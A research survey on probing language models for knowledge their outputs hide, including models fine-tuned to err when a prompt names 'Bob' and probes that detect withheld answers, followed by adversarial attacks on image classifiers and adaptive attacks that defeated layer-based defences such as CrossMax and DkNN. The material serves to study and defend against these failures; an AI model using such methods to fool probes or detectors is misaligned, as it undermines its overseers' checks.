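When a language model makes an error it wasn't deliberately trained to make, it is hard to establish that it ever had the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore trained models to make specific errors. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition problems, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

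They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Probes on middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer. To measure this, Mallen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap recovered,

(A_probe − A_Bob) / (A_Alice − A_Bob),

where each A is an AUROC measured against the correct answers. A_Alice comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and A_Bob from one trained on Bob's labels in his prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap. When they trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice.

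In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes followed Bob's answers instead of the correct ones. But a new probe trained on the correct labels in Bob's prompts reached 0.862 at the final layer, close to the 0.867 in Alice's prompts, so the final layer still held the correct answer in a form that a linear probe could read. The late probes probably failed because the correct answer and the model's output always match in Alice's prompts. A probe trained on them can learn to read either one, and only Bob's prompts show which it learned.

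The middle-layer result is also usable, since Mallen and colleagues chose the layer using only Alice's prompts. They built a detector for unusual patterns in the probes' scores across layers without using any examples of Bob's answers. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

However, the correct answer may be easier to recover when a model's errors are planted than when they are natural. Each model was trained on the correct answers and Bob's errors in the same run, so it had to keep the ability to answer correctly. Some of Bob's rules also depend on the right answer. For example, recognising a sum whose first digit is one too high requires the true sum. A model that makes a natural error, such as naming the wrong author for an obscure book, may never have learned the right answer.

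Recovery also depends on the training method. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery on the hard questions fell from 76% to 69%. On two datasets, about regional capitals and book authors, the models had trouble learning the planted errors, so there was almost no gap to recover.

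*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a method that shows a model several candidate answers and reads from its internal states which one it recognises as correct. In eight models, the method was right 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It still worked when the model withheld an answer it knew. After unlearning, a procedure meant to remove the knowledge, its accuracy dropped to the level for questions whose answers the model did not know.

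### A threshold in the wrong place

An answer can also go wrong at the last step. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one deliberate error. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on layer 18 was right 89.8% of the time on forms of argument it had not been trained on.

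Villuri and colleagues also found information about validity in the model's output logits that its yes-or-no answers did not show. They examined the margin, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If the model must choose between those two words, it answers "yes" whenever the margin is positive. Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887, but every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. For example, if valid conclusions had margins around 4 and invalid ones around 2, a threshold of 0 would give "yes" to both, while a threshold of 3 would separate them.

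Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin almost exactly to the threshold and raised accuracy to about 82%. None of these methods uses the model's hidden states.

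To test the explanation more widely, they varied the wording, answer labels and order of options for five models, making 120 combinations. In the 90 with meaningful labels, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while how well the margin ranked the conclusions varied much less. The other 30 used arbitrary letters as labels, and the larger models sometimes attached these to the wrong meanings, an error that changing the threshold cannot fix.

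| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the smallest model, the threshold accounts for 31 of the 40 points between the output and the probe. The other 9 are the probe's advantage over the margin. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the threshold was already in the right place, so moving it gained nothing. The largest model improved instead because 113 of its free answers contained neither "yes" nor "no", a problem that reading the margin avoids.

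The probe's remaining advantage shrinks from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models get larger. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe was right on about 52 of the 82 conclusions that the model got wrong, but its overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it was wrong on about 30 that the model got right. The remaining advantage also doesn't show that final layers discard knowledge, because in the smallest model the probe's AUROC reached about 0.95 by layer 16 and then levelled off rather than falling.

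Some of the probe's success didn't involve reasoning from the premises either. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, apparently because many of the false conclusions were implausible on their own.

However, a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. They compared the scores of different answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. Their result is therefore still evidence of knowledge that the tested output scores don't reflect. The threshold explanation applies to yes-or-no judgements, and Villuri and colleagues tested it only on artificial tasks and on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

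They also raise a problem for probes on freely written answers. When they asked models to write conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than hidden states did. In the 4-billion-parameter model, under the stricter marking, the AUROC was 0.947 for the text features and 0.818 for the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible without a probe. Short answers such as names probably give fewer clues of this kind.

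Hidden states can help predict whether a model will be right before it states an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for features of the visible text.

### Probes on another model

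A probe might predict a model's errors just by recognising hard questions, in which case another model's activations could work equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a particular model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's own hidden states, and others read a different model's hidden states for the same question.

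On the full test sets, the probes on a model's own states had no consistent advantage, partly because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one would fail usually predicted that the other would too.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other-model probe's AUROC and a perfect score. There was no advantage on mathematics questions. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the facts a model can recall depend on its own training, while the difficulty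 of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem.

The factual advantage was close to zero in early layers, became reliable between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the models, and grew towards the end. If the final layers discarded privileged knowledge, we would expect the advantage to shrink there. The advantage is also hard to use, because finding the questions on which two models differ requires knowing which of them is right.

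*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to features of the prompt improved accuracy by only 2.4 points when predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but by 7.4 points when predicting whether it would refuse or make something up. The model itself produces the refusal, so its hidden states must at some point encode whether it will refuse, but they need not represent whether an answer is true.

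### Turning a signal into better answers

The most direct way to use a probe is to sample several answers and select the one it scores highest. With 1,000 samples per question, Gekhman and colleagues raised average accuracy this way from 21.2% to 23.7%. Selecting the answer with the highest output probability gave 22.3%, so using the hidden states added 1.4 points. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but guaranteeing that requires already knowing the answer.

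Another approach is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this and related methods on 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 (45%) of the hazards. Linear probes on its hidden states distinguished hazardous messages from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

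The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. These counts leave out any new false alarms. Replacing the activations of features associated with hazards changed nothing. A second model, Steerling-8B, is built around readable medical concepts. Adjusting those concepts corrected 17 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 it had caught, and adjusting random concepts did about as well.

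Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but they calculated it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, and the two are different kinds of measure. They also counted a hazard as flagged only if the response contained certain keywords, and a better reading of the same responses raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe's task was also easier than it seems, because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The evidence that the model is difficult to correct is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap.

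Part of that difficulty is that the best direction for reading a property need not be the best one for changing it. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average states with and without the property, and Σ the covariance of the states within each group. In the simplest case, the best linear probe points along

Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Suppose one activation differs by 10 on average between the groups but has a variance of 100 within them, while another differs by 1 and has a variance of 0.1. If the two vary independently, the probe gives them weights of 0.1 and 10, so it relies almost entirely on the second. But the groups differ mostly in the first activation, which barely changes when the model's activations are shifted along the probe's direction.

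Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared steering along the best probe direction with steering along μ₁ − μ₀ in three models, keeping side effects on unrelated text equal. For truthfulness, the probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of μ₁ − μ₀. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a more extreme case. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, but steering the model along the probe's direction made it fabricate more. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) similarly finds separate directions for whether a mathematical problem is solvable and whether the model says it is.

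Even steering in a better-chosen direction may not correct a model's errors. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could partly recognise these failures, but none of 29 versions of steering improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points without using hidden states. A probe for correctness helped somewhat in deciding which answers to withhold, with an AUROC of 0.610, slightly better than five measures of uncertainty.

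A model's internal knowledge might help it decline questions that can't be answered, which is a more modest goal than correcting its errors. In an experiment on 3,369 questions, almost a third of which had no knowable answer, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct identified the unanswerable ones with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds). The model itself declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals had little to do with whether a question could be answered. But the answerable questions came from existing quizzes, while researchers had devised the others to be speculative, subjective or contradictory, so the probe may only have recognised the style of question.

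Sadeghi and Becker used steering to make models refuse to answer more often. They asked 4,000 factual questions, sampled several answers to each, and steered the models towards their average state for questions the models could not answer. They called an error uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further samples, and confident if it repeated it in at least four. The table shows the increase in refusals, in percentage points.

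| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Steering prevented many uncertain errors with a small loss of correct answers, but left most confident errors in place. It rarely produced the right answer. Where the model had given a correct answer in at least one sample, steering corrected 3% to 11% of the errors, about as many as steering in a random direction.

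The researchers also tried steering only the questions that a probe flagged. In Qwen, this kept 84% of the extra refusals on uncertain errors and reduced the loss of correct answers from 3 points to 0.8. In LLaMA, it kept only 65% of the extra refusals. A simpler flag, based on the uncertainty of the model's output at the first token of its answer, kept 90% in LLaMA and roughly halved the loss of correct answers. It did not meet the researchers' standard in Qwen or Gemma.

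## Adversarial attacks and defences built on earlier layers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. For example, a network may label a picture a car when people still see a dog. If the earlier layers still represent the picture as a dog, a defender could take the answer from there. But natural shifts such as blur don't depend on how the network works, whereas an attacker can study the network and adapt to its defences. Defences that use earlier layers have done well against attacks on the output alone, but much worse against attacks that also target those layers.

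Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image. For small colour images the usual limit is 8/255, meaning the attacker may change each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images a network still classifies correctly under such an attack. For ordinary networks it is close to zero at this limit.

### Attacks that fool only the last layers

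In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) froze a ResNet-152 that had been pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10, then trained a linear probe on every layer. They altered 128 test images to fool the network's output. The probes' accuracy on these images fell only slightly at most layers but collapsed at the last few. The probability of the attacker's target class also stayed low until the very last layers. Fort's workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, reports the same pattern.

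The probes on the last few layers failed along with the output, so the output classifier is not the only cause of the error. But every probe was trained on unaltered images, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on attacked images could still recover the true class from the final hidden layer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes, one layer at a time. Accuracy fell to zero at the layer under attack, but attacks on early layers mostly spared the middle and late ones, and attacks on late layers mostly spared the early and middle ones. They call this effect adversarial layer de-correlation. Although later layers compute everything from the early ones, a probe on an early layer can rely on features that the later layers ignore, and an attack on the probe can succeed by changing only those features.

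### An attack changes only what it has to

A typical attack on an image x with true label y looks for the change

δ* = arg max L(f(x + δ), y), with every value of δ between −8/255 and 8/255,

where L is the loss at the network's output. The formula contains no term for the intermediate layers. Since successive layers can amplify a small disturbance, the representation in a middle layer may need to move only a little for the output to change. A probe on that layer then still reads the original class. The attacker had no reason to push the middle layers any further, so their accuracy under this attack is weak evidence that they are robust.

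Individual layers are not robust to attacks aimed at them, since each attacked layer lost all its accuracy. A simple calculation shows that layer de-correlation, though it seems to offer some protection, isn't enough to stop a single change from fooling many layers at once.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose that raising any value by ε changes a probe's score for the wrong class by either +ε or −ε, and that the signs for two probes are random and independent. An attack on the first probe can shift every value in the direction that raises its score, for a total increase of 3,072ε. The second probe's score hardly changes, because its signs match the first probe's on only about half the values. The probes therefore look de-correlated, but an attacker who changes only the values on which the signs agree raises both scores by about 1,536ε, half the effect of a full attack on one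 probe.

With 54 such probes, a change chosen to raise their total score would still raise each one by about 11% of the full effect. De-correlation means an attacker needs a larger change, but whether that protects the network depends on how much change each layer can withstand. Real layers are neither linear nor independent, so only attacks on all of them together can show whether the defence works.

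### Networks with several exits

Networks trained jointly with internal classifiers, or exits, provide such a test. *NEO-KD* (2023) states that the exits depend heavily on one another because they share layers, so an attack on one also reduces the accuracy of all the others. The paper's measurements show a weaker effect than this suggests. It tested a seven-exit network for CIFAR-100 that had gone through adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training set. On images that every exit had classified correctly, an attack on one exit caused that exit to misclassify 73% to 82% of the images and the other exits to misclassify 24% on average.

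Attacks were also less likely to fool exits farther from the one they targeted. Attacks on the last exit fooled the one before it on 36% of the images and the first exit on 16%. This resembles layer de-correlation, although the networks and their training were different.

Training can make the exits more or less alike. Teaching every exit to imitate the last one, a common way to improve early exits, raised the attacks' average success rate at the exits not under attack to 33%. NEO-KD reduced it to 20%. It trains each exit to predict for an attacked image what neighbouring exits predicted for the original. It also assigns each exit a different set of wrong classes to consider, so their mistakes overlap less.

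Attacking all the exits together lowered accuracy more than attacking any one of them. After NEO-KD training, accuracy averaged over the seven exits was 29.0% under the single-exit attack that lowered it most, and 22.9% under an attack that maximised the average loss of all the exits. No exit exceeded 24.5% under the latter attack. Testing only with single-exit attacks therefore overstates how much protection the other exits provide.

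The choice of attack method mattered even more. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, is usually stronger than a simple gradient attack, but on the same network it left an average accuracy of 39.4%, compared with 22.8% for the simple attack. *NEO-KD*'s version of AutoAttack counted an altered image as a success only if it misled all seven of the network's exits, which may explain why AutoAttack appeared weaker.

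### Where the vulnerability begins

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested which layers need retraining to make a network robust. They divided VGG networks and ResNets into six blocks, then reset some blocks of an ordinary network and retrained them on attacked images while keeping the others frozen. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early blocks made the networks much more robust, but retraining only the late blocks did not, which suggests that the last layers alone do not cause the errors. In a ResNet-18, the benefit levelled off after the first seven layers.

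In the reverse experiment, retraining only the first two blocks of a robust network on ordinary images removed its robustness but barely changed its accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, the middle blocks were also important for robustness.

The retrained late blocks in effect probe the frozen early layers, with much more power than a linear probe. They were trained on attacked images, and the attacks in the final test targeted the whole retrained network. If the early layers had held the correct class in a form that survives such attacks, the late blocks should have been able to learn to use it. Their failure is strong evidence that the early layers of an ordinary network are not robust, even though probes on those layers often stay correct when an attack targets the output.

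Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted the activations of a ResNet-50 for ordinary and attacked images. The two sets already differed substantially after the first block, and by the fourth they hardly overlapped. Probes on earlier layers can still classify attacked images correctly, because a representation can be unlike anything in the training data yet lie on the correct side of a probe's boundary.

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that the intermediate layers of adversarially trained networks remained highly vulnerable even when the networks were robust to changes in the pixels. An attack that used this weakness to alter images was about as effective as a standard one.

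### CrossMax: making one bad layer count for less

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a defence to force an attacker to fool many layers together. It gives every layer its own linear classifier and combines their scores. A plain average would be a poor choice, because one layer with an extreme score can outweigh all the others. Their method, CrossMax, works in three steps:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer dominates.
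2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it, so that no class dominates.
3. Take the median score for each class, and choose the class with the highest median.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the final layer strongly favours "car", but two earlier layers still favour "dog". The table lists the scores for dog, car and cat, in that order.

| Layer | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
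|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 4, 1, 0 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −2 |
| Middle layer | 3, 1, 1 | 0, −2, −2 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Final layer, attacked | 1, 9, 0 | −8, 0, −9 | −8, 0, −7 |

The original scores average 2.7 for dog, 3.7 for car and 0.3 for cat, so a plain average gives "car". After step 2, the medians are 0, −2 and −2, so CrossMax gives "dog". This protection fails when the attacker controls a second layer. If the middle layer's scores become 1, 5 and 0, the medians are −4, 0 and −1, and CrossMax also gives "car".

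A plain median of the original scores would also have chosen "dog" in this example. But in a test on ten separately trained networks with a limit of 4/255, using both subtractions raised robust accuracy from 4% to 22%. When combining the layers of a single network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the third-highest score instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

### How much did the layers contribute?

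Besides using CrossMax, the full defence gave the network four copies of each image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, enlarged to the same size and stacked together. Random noise, small shifts and slight changes in contrast and colour made each copy different. Fort and Lakshminarayanan then used CrossMax again to combine several networks. They measured robust accuracy with a version of AutoAttack designed for networks that use randomness.

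| Version of the defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network with multi-resolution inputs | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| One such network, with its layers combined | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three stages of one training run, without combining layers | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| Three separately trained networks, with layers combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |

The final figures, about 72% and 48%, were close to the best published result on CIFAR-10 (73.7%) and above the best on CIFAR-100 (42.7%). Those records relied on adversarial training, which this defence did not use. The same table also lists lower accuracies after each attack in the suite, down to 68.8% and 37.3%. The network's randomness may explain the difference, since the network can classify an altered image correctly on a second attempt.

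Combining the layers of one network added 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. With three networks, combining layers seemed to add only 4 points on CIFAR-10 and half a point on CIFAR-100, though this comparison is imperfect because the networks came from different training runs. Several of these figures are based on only 128 images, so their standard error is about 4 points.

Using CrossMax to combine three copies of one network, saved after each of its last three passes through the training data, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 27 points. This gain is suspicious because near-copies hold little separate knowledge and should have nearly the same weaknesses. It suggests that CrossMax was making the attack itself work badly, not only correcting its effects.

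The layers also contributed less to robustness without the multi-resolution inputs. In an ordinary ResNet-152, the output had lost its accuracy at a perturbation limit of about 3/255. CrossMax applied to the layers still gave some correct answers at 5/255, though this is below the standard limit.

### Gradient masking

An attack usually relies on the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel value moved slightly. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient doesn't point towards nearby adversarial examples, so the attack fails to find them and the network appears more robust than it is. For example, if the loss surface is covered in small bumps, an attack that always moves uphill can stop on the first bump instead of reaching a higher point nearby.

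Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network. They plotted the loss around an image and saw many sharp spikes, most of them caused by the random changes to the input. The surface became much smoother when they fixed the randomness or averaged over it.

CrossMax was another cause, probably because its result depends on only a few of the layers' scores at a time. A small change that weakens the other layers doesn't affect the result, so an attacker can't detect progress from the gradient.

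Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack used in the original evaluation. They modified the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, but the attack found one only 60% of the time. Its failure to find adversarial examples in the original evaluation therefore doesn't show that there were none.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had offered two arguments against masking. First, replacing the last step of CrossMax with an average did not remove all the robustness. Second, attacks allowed to make large changes produced recognisable pictures of the target class. One turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. Attacks on robust networks often produce such pictures, but Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks on some fragile networks do too. Attacks on ME-Net, an earlier defence, also produced interpretable changes, and ME-Net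 proved to have only low robustness.

### What an adaptive evaluation found

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence using its public code and confirmed that it performed as reported against AutoAttack. They then developed adaptive attacks that accounted for the randomness and for CrossMax. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
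| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

To test whether CrossMax gave real protection or only masked weaknesses, they replaced it with a plain average and altered images to fool this simpler network. Those images reduced the full defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33%, compared with 54% for a similar attack on the full defence itself. If CrossMax had been providing the robustness, the images should have failed against the full defence. CrossMax had mainly made existing adversarial examples harder to find.

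The evaluation did not cover the version with 72% accuracy, which combined three networks and was not publicly available. That version used the same randomness and combining rule, so its AutoAttack score is unreliable for the same reasons. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure the layers' contribution separately, so the remaining 11% to 14% accuracy, though better than an ordinary network's, could come from the multi-resolution inputs. A better attack could lower it further.

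They name three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, methods that prove a lower bound on robustness, and randomised smoothing, which combines a model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. They conclude that combining intermediate layers did not provide a fourth approach that holds up.

### The error in the first evaluation

The first version of this evaluation reported that the defence had almost no robustness, but its attack could change images by more than the 8/255 limit. Each round of the attack measured that limit from the previous round's image instead of from the original. After n rounds, the total change could reach about 8n/255, so 20 rounds could move a colour value by as much as 160 out of 255, enough to obscure the picture with noise.

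Fort (2025) found the mistake by trying to reproduce the attack, as he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The changes in his replication reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. Two of the evaluation's authors acknowledged the error. The figures above come from the corrected version, in which a separate program checks the saved images against the original defence and data.

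Fort also ran his own attacks within the limit on a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. He measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the corrected figure of 14%, because the network and the attacks were different. Even if confirmed, 20% would be less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

Fort also questions what counts as a failure, because the original label may no longer be right if an attack changes what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two images that had fooled the defence, along with a short list of possible classes. Most people made the same mistakes as the network, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. But two selected images cannot show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes resembled the new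 class.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

An earlier defence based on intermediate layers, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN; Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), followed a similar course. At each layer, DkNN finds the 75 training images closest to a new image. It then chooses the class with the most neighbours across all layers.

DkNN also computes a credibility score, which is the share of held-out images whose own counts of differently labelled neighbours are at least as high as the test image's. Suppose a network has four layers, giving an image 300 neighbours, and 30 of them have labels other than the predicted class. If a fifth of the held-out images have counts of 30 or more, the credibility is 0.2. A low score means the training data give little support for the prediction.

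Papernot and McDaniel first tried attacks aimed only at the network's output. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. The Basic Iterative Method changes the input in repeated steps to increase the loss, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. They tested the attacks on MNIST, on house-number photographs (SVHN) and on traffic signs (GTSRB).

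| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner: output | Carlini-Wagner: DkNN | Basic Iterative: output | Basic Iterative: DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| SVHN | 4.7% | 80.5% | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| GTSRB | 3.0% | 74.5% | 6.5% | 13.6% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack and the Basic Iterative Method were about equally effective against the output, but DkNN recovered most of the correct answers only for the Carlini-Wagner attack. This fits the idea that the earlier layers stay correct when the attacker changes the input no more than necessary. The Basic Iterative Method kept changing the input past that point and also fooled many of the earlier layers, although it did not target them.

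Papernot and McDaniel also designed an adaptive attack that altered an image until its first-layer representation resembled that of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images. They argued that the successful changes had also made the images ambiguous or misleading to people.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found a stronger attack. Counting neighbours gives an attacker no useful gradient, because the count stays the same until a neighbour enters or leaves the closest 75. They replaced the count with a smooth approximation that took every layer into account. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation limit of 0.2, Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack left DkNN with 88.9% accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to 17.4% at the same limit and to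 zero at a limit of 0.3.

In the successful attacks, the neighbours at the first layer generally still belonged to the correct class. The attacker did not need to change them, because DkNN adds up the neighbours from all layers and those from later layers could outnumber those from the first.

The credibility score detected many of these attacks, but rejecting every image with credibility below 0.1 reduced accuracy on ordinary MNIST images from 98.8% to 91.2%, a poor result for such an easy dataset. Even then, 28% of the attacked images passed at the limit of 0.2. Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed their attack to raise credibility, so an attack designed to do that might pass more often.

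### Later proposals

Defences have continued to build on the observation that middle layers stay correct. *FACM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses classifiers on intermediate layers to correct the output, and offers a proof that attacks affect these layers less than the last one. The images that the classifiers on the first few layers all label correctly include every image that all the network's classifiers label correctly. An altered image can therefore leave the smaller set but stay in the larger one, where the early classifiers are still right about it. The argument doesn't rule out other changes, within the same limit on the attack, that take the image out of both sets.

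In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a vote among layers. They calculate the average representation of each class at every layer and compare a new image with these averages. If the image is not similar enough to any class over several layers, they treat it as attacked and let three middle layers vote on the answer. Otherwise, they accept the network's output.

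On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues' method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked images from 4.9% to 46.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 92.2% to 80.0%. A network with adversarial training reached 50.7% on attacked images and 78.5% on ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off, since their method does not require adversarial training, and conclude that ordinary networks have some robustness of their own.

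The experiments don't support that conclusion, because all the attacks targeted the output of the undefended network and none targeted the similarity check or the vote. An attack on the output directly targets the answer that an adversarially trained network gives, but it affects the vote only incidentally. The comparison therefore favours the voting method.

Sun and colleagues also used attacked images to set up the defence, although they describe it as needing no prior information about attacks. They set the threshold to separate ordinary images from attacked ones, and chose the voting layers by their accuracy on attacked test images. The method still misclassified more than half of the attacked images, even though the attacker did not take the vote into account.

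Other recent work uses intermediate layers to detect attacks without trying to recover the correct label. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) trains additional networks to cluster each class more tightly in the intermediate layers. Feeding the refined features to older detectors, including DkNN, improved their results. On a ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the best combination had F1 scores of 77 to 89 out of 100 against four standard attacks. The F1 score combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

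*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that process images and text. Its detector checks for unusual features at three points: the first block of the vision part, a later block, and the step that passes visual information to the language model. When tested on a different type of attack from the one used to choose the features, it caught 90% of attacked images, and 97.8% of the images it flagged had been attacked. Without the third point, it caught 79%. Ten attacked images and 800 ordinary ones were enough to build a version with an F1 score of about 80.

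The first block was a strong detector on its own, and deeper blocks caught fewer attacks. This agrees with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that attacked images already look different after the first block. An early layer can therefore help detect attacks that aren't designed to evade it. But an attacker who knows about the detector can try to make the early activations look normal, and Sitawarin and Wagner note that many previous detectors based on hidden layers failed against such attackers.
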